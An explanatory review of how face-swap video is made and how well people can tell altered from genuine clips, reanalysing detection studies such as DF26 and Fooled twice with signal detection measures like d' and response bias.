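# How well people can tell identity-altered face video from unaltered video, and what a near-chance result means

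## Face swaps and the test of whether viewers notice them

Identity-altered face video is footage in which software has changed who a person appears to be. The most common kind is the face swap, which replaces the inner face in an existing video (roughly from the eyebrows to the chin) with another person's and keeps the original hair, body, head movement and scene. Face swaps are one type of deepfake. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025), a review of 40 studies, traces that word to a Reddit user, u/deepfakes, who shared such videos in 2017.

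To test whether viewers notice face swaps, researchers typically show people some altered clips and some unaltered ones and ask which are which. In quite a few studies, viewers score close to chance. Whether such a score means the edited faces look just like real ones depends on what the software did to the footage and what the viewers had to do.

### How software makes a face swap

A face swap combines the original performer, the person the camera filmed, with the inserted identity, the person whose face the software puts into the footage. Technical papers mostly call them "source" and "target", but use these words inconsistently. In *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods, the source supplies the identity and the target supplies everything else. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a popular free tool, uses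 "source" for the inserted identity in one passage and for the original performer in another. *Practical Digital Disguises* (Wilson, Shic and colleagues, 2022) avoids the ambiguity by using "character face" and "original face".

DeepFaceLab is old by now, but it keeps the stages of the work separate, which makes them easy to follow.

A detector first locates the face in every frame, and a second program marks landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lips. The software uses these landmarks to rotate, scale and shift each face into a standard position. It can also smooth the landmarks over neighbouring frames so that the new face does not jitter. Another network then outlines the face and leaves out anything in front of it, such as fingers, hair or glasses.

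Detecting faces is harder than it sounds. Wilson and colleagues ran DeepFaceLab on recordings of children in a clinic, who spin in their chairs and run about. In four sample sessions, automatic detection found the child's face in 54% to 95% of the frames where it should have, and a person had to fill in most of the rest by hand. When the detector misses a face, the software can't swap it, and the performer's own face stays on screen.

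DeepFaceLab then generates the new face using an encoder, a network that compresses a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and a decoder, a network that rebuilds a picture from such a list. It trains one encoder, E, for both people and a separate decoder for each, with D-perf for the performer and D-ins for the inserted identity. Training adjusts the networks until D-perf(E(x)) is close to x for any picture x of the performer, and D-ins(E(y)) is close to y for any picture y of the inserted identity. Because the encoder serves both people, it captures what their faces have in common, such as gaze direction or how far the mouth is open, while each decoder captures the look of one face.

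To make the swap, the software encodes a frame x of the performer and decodes it with the inserted person's decoder, producing D-ins(E(x)). The result shows the inserted person's face with the performer's expression and pose. The simplest version of this design carries over too little of the performer's lighting, and Petrov and colleagues built a more complex one to correct that.

Finally, the software undoes the alignment in each frame and puts the generated face where the original was. It shifts the colours towards the performer's skin tone, blends the two images along the outline of the face, and sharpens the result, because generated faces tend to be smooth, without moles or wrinkles. Most of the flaws that viewers report, which researchers call artefacts, come from this stage or from a poor fit in the previous one. Examples include a visible edge, a patch of the wrong skin tone, or a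 blurred face on a sharp body.

Newer tools have dropped the slow training for each pair of people. Many of them take the identity from a single photograph: a face-recognition network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and a general-purpose generator uses the list while it redraws the performer's face. Tools that treat each frame on its own can still produce flicker, so recent systems generate runs of frames together. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, report a system of this kind that runs at about 20 frames per second on one consumer graphics card and stays stable over videos of up to ten minutes. Its blending step fits in one line:

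output = M × generated face + (1 − M) × original footage

M is a mask that equals 1 over the inner face and falls smoothly to 0 outside it. Where M is 0, the generated face contributes nothing. The system applies the mask to a compressed version of the video, not to the pixels.

### One clip, two people

A face swap changes only the small area inside the mask. The original performer's hair, ears, neck, hands, clothes and posture remain, as do their head movements and the timing of each smile. The voice usually stays too, since the software edits only the picture, though an editor can change the sound separately.

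*Welcome to Chechnya*, a documentary about gay men and women fleeing persecution, for example, uses face swaps on the people filmed. Ryan Laney, who supervised the effects, told Awards Daily that the expressions and emotions on screen are all the filmed person's, and that only the shapes of the eyebrows, lips and nose differ. The director, David France, also altered the voices, according to MIT Docubase.

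A face-swapped clip contains cues to the identities of two people. Viewers who know neither person can only look for artefacts or odd movement, while those who know either one may notice that the face and body belong to different people.

Some edits replace more than the inner face. Becker, Conduit and colleagues (2024), in *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?*, distinguish face swaps from whole-head replacement and from "puppetry" deepfakes, which keep only the performer's movement and replace everything visible, including hair and shoulders. Puppetry therefore leaves no blending edge across the cheeks and doesn't keep the performer's ears.

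Other edits do not change the person's identity. A lip-sync edit redraws the mouth so that the person appears to say different words. An expression edit, or reenactment, makes a person's face follow someone else's expressions and head pose. A wholly generated clip has no original performer, because a model produces the entire scene from a text description or a still picture.

News reports and some papers use "deepfake" for face swaps, lip-sync edits and wholly generated video alike, so it matters which kind a figure covers. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed viewers silent clips of people speaking in public. Viewers recognised 52.6% of the wholly generated clips as fake, compared with 74.5% of the fakes in a collection of face swaps and talking-face edits. We can't infer much about how well people detect face swaps from a figure for generated video or for lip-sync edits.

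### The basic experiment

The researcher plays clips in random order, often half of them altered and half not. After each clip, the viewer judges whether it was altered, and the researcher counts how many judgements were right.

In *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026), 89 participants had four practice trials and then watched 40 ten-second clips, 20 real and 20 fake. After each clip, they rated it on a slider from 0 (real) to 100 (fake). Most studies show the footage itself, but to isolate movement, the researchers showed moving dots on a black background that traced the landmarks of each face. This left out skin, edges and every other visible flaw.

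The studies that Somoray and colleagues reviewed had between 19 and 11,088 participants and used anywhere from one deepfake to 100 pairs of deepfakes and authentic clips. Some asked participants to choose between "real" and "fake", while others asked for a rating or a level of confidence. Somoray and colleagues decided against pooling the results statistically because the designs and measures differed so much.

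Whatever the format, a sensible score needs two counts. A hit is an altered clip that the viewer calls altered. A false alarm is an unaltered clip that the viewer calls altered. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) gives both for a set of 780 judgements on deepfake and real videos:

| | Viewer answered "fake" | Viewer answered "real" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake video | 282 (hits) | 108 (misses) | 390 |
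| Real video | 82 (false alarms) | 308 (correct) | 390 |

The hit rate was 282 out of 390 (72%), and the false-alarm rate was 82 out of 390 (21%). Overall, viewers were right 76% of the time.

The hit rate alone doesn't show whether viewers can tell deepfakes from unaltered clips, so false alarms, the unaltered clips they call fake, matter too. A viewer who answers "fake" to everything catches all 390 deepfakes but also raises 390 false alarms. Most people are less extreme but still lean toward one answer, and researchers have ways to separate that leaning from the ability to tell clips apart.

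The same reasoning applies to low hit rates. Shykula and colleagues call their 52.6% "near chance", but their viewers also recognised 76.0% of the real videos. They called 53% of the fakes and only 24% of the genuine clips fake, so they could plainly tell the two apart to some extent. In an older user study in *VideoForensicsHQ* (2020), the hit rate alone makes viewers look better at detection than they were. The 61 viewers called 34% of a set of high-quality expression edits fake, but they also called 15% of the unmodified videos fake, a difference of only 19 percentage points.

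*You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), a security study, treats "genuine" as the positive answer. Its "false positive rate" of 26.68% is therefore the share of fakes that viewers accepted as real, which most people would call misses. Treating "fake" as the positive answer instead gives a hit rate of 73.32% and a false-alarm rate of 11.78%. Papers that define "positive" differently use "false positive" for opposite mistakes, so their false positive rates can't be compared directly.

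### Can viewers tell, and does the face look natural?

The experiment tests whether viewers can tell altered clips from unaltered ones. It doesn't test how natural the edited face is, meaning how much it looks and moves like a real person's face, though people easily confuse the two. A viewer may know that a clip is a swap, because the face belongs to a film star and the body doesn't, and still find the face perfectly lifelike. A viewer may also miss a swap that looks slightly off, because the genuine clips in the set are blurry and look slightly off too.

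Security researchers mostly need to know whether viewers notice a face swap. In 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, a reporter describes a Microsoft Teams call in which his own face, including the stubble and the bags under his eyes, appeared live on another man's body. The software, Haotian AI, is sold to scammers. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes become part of organized crime's industrial technology stack* quotes a warning from the UN's drugs and crime office that criminals now use fake video and voice during live calls. A face that looks a bit stiff can still do harm if the person on the other end of the call doesn't notice the swap.

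Developers of face-editing tools care more about appearance, and in their user studies they often don't ask whether a video is real or fake. *GaussianSwap* (2026), for example, reports a test in which 15 people compared the new tool with five older ones over 18 pairs of swapped videos, giving 270 answers in all. One question was which video had better temporal consistency, or steadiness from frame to frame. Both videos in each pair were swaps, so the answers can rank the tools but can't show how close the best one comes to genuine footage.

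Automatic measures don't settle the question either. Li and colleagues sort the usual ones into two groups, accuracy (whether the identity was transferred and the pose and expression were preserved) and realism, and a tool can do well on one and poorly on the other. Luo and colleagues found that two rival tools matched the inserted identity more closely than theirs did, but one visibly changed the lighting and head pose, and the other looked less realistic in the examples shown. Petrov and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2020 that naturalness is hard to quantify.

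Psychologists want to use edited faces in experiments because an edit can change the face while keeping the performance the same. With ordinary video, a researcher who wants to know whether a speaker's race affects credibility has to film two speakers, who will differ in many other ways. Becker and colleagues list studies that have used deepfakes to alter a speaker's race, a teacher's attractiveness, or whether a person makes eye contact, smiles and nods. This only works if people respond to the edited face as they would to a real one, so in their own experiment with puppetry deepfakes, Becker and colleagues did not tell viewers about any editing. They asked how intense and how genuine the expressions seemed, and only afterwards whether anything had looked unusual. These questions test how natural the faces seem, which a detection score would measure poorly.

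Some face swaps are meant to protect the person in the video. Wilson and colleagues used recordings of patients aged 5 to 16 in autism assessments. Swapping the children's faces could let clinicians share such videos for training or research without revealing who the children are, provided the swap preserves gaze and expression, which clinicians look at. Blurring the face destroys both. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the clinician can tell that the face is a swap.

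*Welcome to Chechnya* went further. Watermark Out News' *New documentary cloaks anonymous sources in 'face doubles'* reports that 22 volunteers lent their faces, and quotes the worry behind the idea, that testimony from people hidden behind a curtain fails to win the public's empathy. The film therefore needed faces that could show emotion, but it did not need to fool anyone. According to The Batch's *Protected by deepfakes*, the filmmakers deliberately blurred the new faces so that audiences would know the identities were hidden. Viewers in a detection experiment would presumably spot those clips easily.

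## Turning answers into a score, and what counts as chance

Signal detection theory is the standard way to turn the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) into separate measures of how well a viewer tells altered from unaltered video and how much the viewer favors one answer. Psychologists first used it to study perception and later applied it to memory, lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury decisions.

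### Separating ability from leaning

Suppose each clip gives the viewer some amount of evidence of editing, such as a flicker, an odd patch of skin or a stiff mouth. The amount varies, and unaltered clips give some too, because bad lighting or heavy compression can make a genuine face look odd. If the edit is at all visible, altered clips give more evidence on average, but the ranges for altered and unaltered clips overlap. The viewer sets a cutoff, which psychologists call the criterion, and answers "altered" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

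Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas that recover this picture from the two rates:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The measure d′, pronounced "d prime", is the viewer's sensitivity. It is the distance between the average evidence from altered clips and the average evidence from unaltered clips, in standard deviations, and it is zero when viewers can't tell the two apart at all. The measure c is response bias, the viewer's leaning towards one answer. It is the distance of the viewer's cutoff for answering "altered" from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means a leaning towards "real", and a negative c means a leaning towards "altered".

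The function z converts a share into a point on the normal distribution (the bell curve), measured in standard deviations from the middle. That share of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Most spreadsheets can calculate z (NORMSINV in Excel).

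The viewers in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, for example, called 72% of the deepfakes and 21% of the real videos fake. The 72% rate puts the average deepfake z(0.72) = 0.58 standard deviations above the cutoff, and the 21% rate puts the average real video 0.81 below it. The gap between the two averages is d' = 0.58 + 0.81 = 1.39. The bias, c = −(0.58 − 0.81)/2, is about 0.11, a slight leaning towards "real".

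Subtracting the rates directly would be simpler, but it would treat every ten-point gain as equal. Going from 50% to 60% takes a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, while going from 89% to 99% takes 1.1, because few clips lie in the tail of the curve.

Measuring sensitivity separately from the cutoff can change what a researcher concludes. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This usually happens because their cutoff changes, so remedies meant to improve their ability to spot faults would fail. Similarly, a viewer who flags fewer face swaps near the end of a long session may still tell them from unaltered video as well as before.

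The formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve for both kinds of clip and that both curves have the same spread. If either assumption is wrong, d' changes when the viewer's cutoff moves, even if their ability stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread the more doubtful assumption, and a pair of rates from a real-or-fake task can't test it. Face swaps probably violate it, because a set of altered clips often mixes glaring failures with nearly perfect edits and so varies more than the genuine footage.

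If a viewer catches every altered clip or never raises a false alarm, z is infinite and d' is undefined. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the totals of altered and unaltered clips, before calculating the rates. Five hits out of five then become 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

### Why percent correct can mislead

When half the clips are altered, the share of correct answers is 0.5 + (H − F)/2. This share depends on the viewer's cutoff for calling a clip altered as well as on their ability to tell the two kinds of clip apart.

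Georgeson's teaching notes, *Sensitivity and Bias*, give a made-up example about X-rays. Doctors find 80 of 100 tumours and wrongly flag 20 of 100 healthy plates. A machine finds 98 of the tumours and wrongly flags 38 healthy plates. Both are right 80% of the time, but d' is 1.68 for the doctors and 2.36 for the machine. The machine separates the plates better, but its strong bias towards "tumour" (c = −0.87) lowers its percent correct. With an unbiased cutoff, it would be right 88% of the time. Bias in either direction makes percent correct understate how well a viewer can tell two kinds of image apart.

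Unequal numbers of altered and unaltered clips make this worse. If p is the proportion of altered clips, then

share correct = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

A viewer who answers "altered" every time has H = 1 and F = 1, and so scores exactly p. If 80% of the clips are altered, this viewer scores 80%, and one who always answers "real" scores 20%. A viewer who can't tell altered clips from real ones can score anywhere between those figures, depending only on how often they answer "altered", so comparing their score with 50% doesn't show whether they can tell the difference.

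A viewer with some real ability, d' = 0.77, who judges the same clips with a cutoff in the middle scores 65%, well below the viewer who calls every clip altered without looking. With the best cutoff for that mix, which is very low, d' is still 0.77, but the viewer calls 99% of the altered clips and 92% of the unaltered ones altered. The score is then 80.4%, less than half a point above that of the viewer who isn't looking.

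Viewers adjust to the proportion of altered clips if they know or can guess it. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* explains that the best cutoff depends on how common the signal is and on what each mistake costs. For airport baggage screeners, the rarity of bombs is a reason to hesitate before raising an alarm, while the disaster that could follow from missing one is a reason to raise it readily. People typically move their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough. A study with 80% altered clips will therefore probably get a higher hit rate than a study with 50%, even if the clips are equally convincing.

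### What an undetectable clip scores

The hit rate for a perfect altered clip isn't necessarily zero or 50%, because some viewers may still call it altered, and viewers who are guessing may not choose each answer equally often.

If an edit leaves no visible evidence, altered and unaltered clips give viewers the same range of evidence. Viewers apply the same cutoff to both, so the expected hit rate equals the false-alarm rate. If they call 24% of the unaltered clips fake, they'll also call about 24% of the undetectably altered ones fake. The hit rate would be 50% only if they also called half the unaltered clips fake.

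This holds when the genuine clips are a fair comparison and viewers see altered and genuine clips in the same session, without knowing which is which. The hit rate can fall below the false-alarm rate, by luck or because the altered clips look cleaner than the genuine ones.

### The DF26 study

In *DF26*'s human study, Shykula and colleagues describe one result as near chance when it isn't, and they report another that is at chance.

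Their volunteers were students, mostly from technical universities. In each session, a student watched 30 muted clips of about five seconds, in random order, and labelled each one real or fake. Half were fake, but the students didn't know that. The instructions asked only for their honest overall impression, and students could replay a clip up to ten times. The researchers drew five real and five fake clips from each of three collections: their own DF26 clips, which are wholly generated by AI and aren't face swaps; *Celeb-DF++* (2025), which contains face swaps and talking-face edits; and DeepSpeak v2, a set of audiovisual deepfakes.

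Shykula and colleagues did not record who took part in the 232 sessions. They estimated the number of people from the timing of the sessions, assuming that anyone repeating the study would start again within ten minutes. Their estimate was 118 people, which implies that many took part more than once.

The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, and the last two follow from them.

| Collection | Fakes called fake (H) | Real clips called fake (F) | d' | c |
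|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Celeb-DF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.35 | 0.02 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 1.13 | 0.04 |

Shykula and colleagues call the 52.6% hit rate "barely above chance", comparing it with 50% instead of with the false-alarm rate of 24.0%. The generated clips were clearly harder to spot than those in the other two collections, but the d' of 0.77, though modest, is clearly above zero, the value for chance performance.

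These viewers were about as likely to miss a fake as to catch it, so "near chance" fairly describes the risk from the fakes. It doesn't describe their overall performance, because they wrongly judged only a quarter of the genuine speakers to be fake, while a coin toss would have misjudged half.

The 52.6% figure may also be slightly too high. The paper's supplement lists the answers for each generator, and these add up to 588 hits out of 1,151, or 51.1%, which gives a d' of 0.73. For the other two collections, the counts match the published percentages. The difference doesn't change the conclusion.

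A viewer who doesn't know where a clip comes from can't keep a separate cutoff for each source, so the values of c need care when they show a leaning towards "real" for DF26 and none for the other collections. These values measure the cutoff from the midpoint between the average genuine clip and the average fake. For experiments like this, which mix signals of several strengths and share one false-alarm rate, Landy measures the cutoff from the average no-signal trial instead. Measured that way, the cutoffs for the three collections are nearly the same, at 0.71, 0.69 and 0.61 standard deviations above the average genuine clip. For Celeb-DF++ this is almost exactly the midpoint. DF26's fakes produce less evidence, which lowers the midpoint, so the same cutoff counts as a leaning towards "real".

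The 52.6% therefore depends partly on which other clips were in the session. Shykula and colleagues found that viewers tended to label about half of the clips in a session real, even though nobody had told them the mix. In a session of only DF26 clips, viewers might well have lowered their cutoff to label about half of them real. With the cutoff at the midpoint, the same d' of 0.77 would give a hit rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 35%.

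### Results for each generator

The average also covers very different clips. Seven video generators made the DF26 fakes. Some worked only from a written description ("text-to-video"), and three also made clips starting from the first frame of a real video ("image-to-video"). The table gives the result for each, with d' calculated using the shared false-alarm rate of 24.0%.

| Generator | Mode | Answers | Called fake | d' |
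|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | text | 132 | 76.5% | 1.43 |
| Wan 2.6 | text | 125 | 75.2% | 1.39 |
| Kling 3.0 | text | 118 | 58.5% | 0.92 |
| Wan 2.2 | text | 117 | 52.1% | 0.76 |
| Veo 3.1 | text | 118 | 47.5% | 0.64 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | image | 113 | 46.0% | 0.61 |
| LTX 2.3 | text | 97 | 45.4% | 0.59 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | text | 96 | 42.7% | 0.52 |
| Wan 2.2 | image | 128 | 33.6% | 0.28 |
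| LTX 2.3 | image | 107 | 25.2% | 0.04 |

Viewers called 25.2% of LTX 2.3's image-to-video clips fake, compared with 24.0% of the genuine ones. This is chance performance in this experiment because, according to the supplement, the expected score for a fake with no perceptible evidence is the false-alarm rate. Someone who assumed chance was 50% would wrongly conclude that viewers did much worse than chance on these clips.

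If we treat the 107 answers as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 18% to 34%, so d' could still be as high as 0.3. Showing that there is no difference, or only a trivial one, requires a different kind of test.

These clips still contained traces of alteration that software could detect but people couldn't see. They were among the easier fakes for three of the automatic detectors in the paper, which scored 79.5 to 83.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A chance-level score for human viewers therefore describes only how well people did with muted clips of about five seconds.

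Some of the visible differences might also have nothing to do with how well a generator draws people. Shykula and colleagues did not equalise the clips' frame rates or the amount of data per second, and the freely downloadable generators produced files with a quarter to a third as much data per second as the real clips, which might have given some fakes away. These differences can't have helped viewers much with the image-to-video clips from Wan 2.2, which ran at only 16 frames per second and still had the second-lowest hit rate.

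### Face swaps in the same sessions

Celeb-DF++ supplied the face swaps, which the students saw mixed in with everything else. Its genuine clips had a false-alarm rate of 24.5%. For InSwapper, a freely available tool, viewers called 20 of 46 swaps fake, so

d' = z(0.435) − z(0.245) = −0.16 + 0.69 = 0.53

For BlendFace, they called 36 of 45 fake, so

d' = z(0.800) − z(0.245) = 0.84 + 0.69 = 1.53

| Face-swap method | Answers | Called fake | d' |
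|---|---|---|---|
| HifiFace | 48 | 41.7% | 0.48 |
| InSwapper | 46 | 43.5% | 0.53 |
| SimSwap | 38 | 50.0% | 0.69 |
| BlendFace | 45 | 80.0% | 1.53 |

Viewers did better than guessing on the SimSwap, InSwapper and HifiFace clips, because they called each kind fake more often than they called genuine clips fake. They still caught only half of the SimSwap clips and fewer of the other two. These swaps were harder to spot than the average DF26 clip, even though the Celeb-DF++ fakes as a whole were easier. The 74.5% for the whole collection comes largely from talking-face edits that viewers found easy, such as LivePortrait's, which they caught 94% of the time.

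These estimates are imprecise, though, because the samples are small. With 46 answers, the 95% interval for the InSwapper hit rate runs from about 30% to 58%, which corresponds to a d' between about 0.2 and 0.9. The four methods in the table were also selected from 22 sources of fakes in Celeb-DF++, each with 34 to 84 answers. With so many small samples, some will come out low partly by luck, so we shouldn't put much weight on the order of the bottom three. The gap between them and BlendFace is large enough to take more seriously.

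### One clip or two

In some studies, viewers see two clips, one altered and one not, and must pick the altered one. With the same ability, people score higher on this forced choice than when they judge clips one at a time.

For single clips, an unbiased viewer puts the cutoff midway between the two averages, d'/2 from each. The share of correct answers is then Φ(d'/2), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a number of standard deviations back into a share. In a forced choice, the viewer can compare the evidence from the two clips and pick the one with more. The difference in evidence averages d', but its standard deviation is √2 rather than 1 because both amounts vary, so the share correct is Φ(d'/√2).

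| d' | Single clips, no leaning | Forced choice between two clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 0.77 | 65% | 71% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 86% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |

A study that reports 71% and one that reports 65% may thus have found the same sensitivity. Viewers of the DF26 clips were right on 64.3% of them, slightly under 65% because they leaned toward one answer. Some detection studies have used both tasks, and their percentages can't be compared without conversion.

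Georgeson points out that researchers often describe an experiment as a forced choice between two alternatives when the viewer saw a single item and had two buttons to press. A viewer who must answer "real" or "fake" to one clip is doing the single-clip task. Applying the forced-choice formula to a score of 65% on this task would give a d' of 0.54 instead of 0.77.

A forced choice removes the bias towards answering "real" or "altered", since one of the clips is always altered. Landy notes that people can still favour a position, such as the second clip, so a researcher should vary which clip comes first. If the two clips show the same scene, viewers can also compare them detail by detail. The formula doesn't account for this, and the result may be a poor guide to how well they would judge a single clip.

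### Ratings and the area under the curve

Researchers can ask viewers how sure they are that a video is altered, instead of asking for a yes or no, using a five-point scale or a slider like the one in *Interpretable facial dynamics*. They can then calculate hit and false-alarm rates at every possible cutoff. On a five-point scale where 5 means "certainly altered", counting only 5s as "altered" gives one pair of rates, counting 4s and 5s gives another, and so on down to 2, for four pairs in all.

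Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each cutoff produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it measures sensitivity without depending on any one cutoff. The area is 0.5 if viewers can't tell the clips apart and 1 if they separate them perfectly. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen altered clip gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counting as half. In theory, that equals the share correct in a forced choice between two clips.

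Researchers can also use ratings to check the assumption of equal spread. If it holds, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with a slope of 1.

Detection software is usually scored by the area under the ROC curve, so the area allows a rough comparison between people and programs. The DF26 viewers' d' of 0.77 corresponds to an area of 0.71, if the assumptions hold. Of the nine programs that Shykula and colleagues ran on the same collection, the best reached 0.697 and several were close to 0.5. The viewers, whom the paper places near chance, did about as well as the best program.

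What counts as chance therefore depends on the task:

| Task | Result for a viewer who extracts no information |
|---|---|
| Single clips, half altered | 50% correct overall, with H = F |
| Single clips, 80% altered | 20% to 80% correct, depending on leaning |
| Picking the altered clip out of two | 50% correct |
| Picking the altered clip out of four | 25% correct |
| Rating each clip | an area under the curve of 0.5 |

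### Pooled answers and the average viewer

All the d' values calculated here for DF26 use hits and false alarms, each pooled across all viewers, so they only approximate the average viewer's sensitivity.

Suppose two viewers both have a d' of 1. One is suspicious (c = −1) and calls 93% of the altered clips and 69% of the unaltered ones altered. The other is trusting (c = 1) and calls 31% and 7% of them altered, respectively. Pooling their answers gives a hit rate of 62% and a false-alarm rate of 38%. The pooled d' is only 0.62, lower than either viewer's own, because their biases are opposite. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore recommend pooling only for people with similar sensitivity and bias.

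The alternative is to calculate d' for each person and average the results, which works badly when each person has judged only a few clips. In one DF26 session, a viewer saw five fakes from each collection, so their hit rate for a collection could only be a multiple of 20%, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. Hautus (1997), in *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data*, compared the two methods in simulations. Pooling was more accurate when each person had few trials, and averaging was more accurate when each had many. The number of trials at which averaging becomes more accurate depends on the true sensitivity, the average bias, and how much people's cutoffs vary.

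Pooling was probably the better choice for DF26 because there were so few clips per person. If the students differed a lot in how suspicious they were, the average student's d' was somewhat higher than 0.77.

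## What detection studies have found

Since 2019, viewers in most experiments on face-altered video have done better than chance, usually with a d' between about 0.4 and 1.5. Several of the best-known results come from one collection of ten-second clips, and even those results differ by more than a factor of two.

### Still frames from altered videos

In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) tested people on single frames. They altered 1,000 YouTube videos with four programs. DeepFakes and FaceSwap swap faces, while Face2Face and NeuralTextures change expressions. The 204 viewers, mostly computer science students, each judged 60 frames, half of them unaltered. Each frame stayed on screen for two, four or six seconds, and the viewer answered "real" or "fake" after it disappeared.

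Viewers were right 68.7% of the time on uncompressed frames, 66.6% on lightly compressed ones and 58.7% on heavily compressed ones. The time limit made no significant difference. The main text gives no overall hit and false-alarm rates, so we can only estimate sensitivity (d'). It would be 0.97, 0.86 and 0.44 for viewers with no bias toward answering "real" or "altered", and somewhat higher for viewers with a bias either way. Heavy compression roughly halved viewers' sensitivity, although the edits were the same.

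These figures combine face swaps with expression edits, which viewers found harder to detect. Rössler and colleagues suggest that an expression edit leaves only subtle flaws because it changes so little of what the picture shows. They describe accuracy on NeuralTextures as below random chance, meaning below 50%, but it can still be above the false-alarm rate.

### Ten-second clips of strangers

The Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest for detection software that ran from 2019 to 2020, gave researchers a dataset of more than 100,000 deepfakes and the genuine videos used to make them. The clips show unknown people saying uncontroversial things in ordinary rooms. Most of the deepfakes are face swaps, but the organisers also used a few other methods, including a talking-head generator.

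In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) used 16 videos from this collection, each in a genuine and an altered version. They recruited 210 people online, most of them British. Each viewer saw one version of every video, eight altered and eight genuine, and could replay them at will. Before starting, viewers read in the instructions that each clip had a 50% chance of being a deepfake, and they had to answer questions about those instructions.

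Viewers were right 57.6% of the time, and they answered "authentic" 67.4% of the time. Together these two figures give the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

H − F = 2 × 0.576 − 1 = 0.152

H + F = 2 × (1 − 0.674) = 0.652

In the study by Köbis and colleagues, participants identified 40% of the deepfakes and mistook 25% of the authentic clips for deepfakes, which gives a sensitivity (d') of 0.43. The researchers averaged each person's d' instead and got 0.48, with a bias (c) of 0.52 towards answering "real". Fourteen people called every clip authentic. Neither a cash bonus for accuracy nor a text about the dangers of deepfakes changed the scores.

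The paper's subtitle is *People cannot detect deepfakes but think they can*. The first half is too strong, since sensitivity was low but clearly above zero. It also varied enormously between clips. Köbis and colleagues plot the results for each of the 16 videos, and four of them account for most of what viewers could detect:

| Videos | Altered version called fake | Genuine version called fake | d' |
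|---|---|---|---|
| The four easiest | 67% | 19% | 1.33 |
| The other twelve | 31% | 27% | 0.12 |

Viewers spotted a few swaps quite easily and could hardly tell the rest from the originals, so almost none of the clips had a d' near the average of 0.48. Singling out the four swaps with the highest hit rates exaggerates this difference a little, but about 105 people judged each version, so chance can explain little of it.

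The subtitle's claim that people think they can detect deepfakes holds up better than its claim that they cannot. After each clip, viewers rated their chance of being right on a scale from 50% to 100%, and the average was about 78%. At the end, they also overestimated their total score, even though a good estimate earned them money. The worst performers were the most overconfident, partly because people with low scores have more room to overestimate.

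### Two clips side by side

Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, showed the same contest's videos on a public website. In their first experiment, 5,524 visitors saw a deepfake next to the video it was made from and tried to pick the fake. They saw the answer after each pair. The researchers had chosen the 56 deepfakes from a pool that their detection software had missed, and dropped any with obvious fast flicker.

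More than 83% of viewers picked correctly on half of the pairs, fewer than 65% on 12 pairs, and fewer than 50% on three. The paper reports results for each pair but no overall hit rate, and a forced choice has no separate false-alarm rate. By the forced-choice formula, a pair that 83% of viewers get right has a d' of 1.35.

Köbis and colleagues seem to have drawn their clips from the same pool of about 3,000 hard cases, yet their viewers did far worse. The formula explains little of the gap, because a d' of 0.48 should give about 63% correct on pairs. A more likely reason is that the two videos in each pair were identical except for the edit. A viewer who sees a moustache on only one of the faces can pick the one that seems wrong without knowing what a deepfake looks like. The website's visitors had also come by choice and may have been more motivated than paid participants.

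Groh and colleagues report that 82% of the visitors who saw at least ten pairs beat the software that won the contest, which scored 65%. The comparison favors people because the software had the harder task of judging single clips, and it was tested on a different set of videos.

### One clip at a time

Their second experiment used single clips and allows a fairer comparison. The researchers drew 25 deepfakes and 25 genuine clips at random from the contest's final test set and told viewers that half were fake. Viewers rated each clip on a slider from certain it was a deepfake to certain it wasn't. The researchers recruited 304 people, matched to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, who saw 20 clips each. Another 9,188 people found the site on their own.

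On clips shown normally, excluding answers of exactly 50–50, the recruited viewers had a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 25% (d' = 0.92). The visitors had rates of 68% and 22% (d' = 1.22). Both groups leaned slightly towards answering "real".

The recruited viewers became more willing to call any clip a deepfake as the session went on. By the last clip, they were about 18% better at identifying fakes and 18% worse at identifying genuine clips, so their overall accuracy did not change.

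Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, ran the largest recruited study of these videos. The 1,901 viewers, University of Florida undergraduates with an average age of 20, each rated 70 ten-second clips, half of them deepfakes. The researchers had first removed clips with bad lighting or sound, more than one person, or an altered soundtrack. Viewers called 50% of the deepfakes and 25% of the genuine clips fake, which gives a d' of 0.67.

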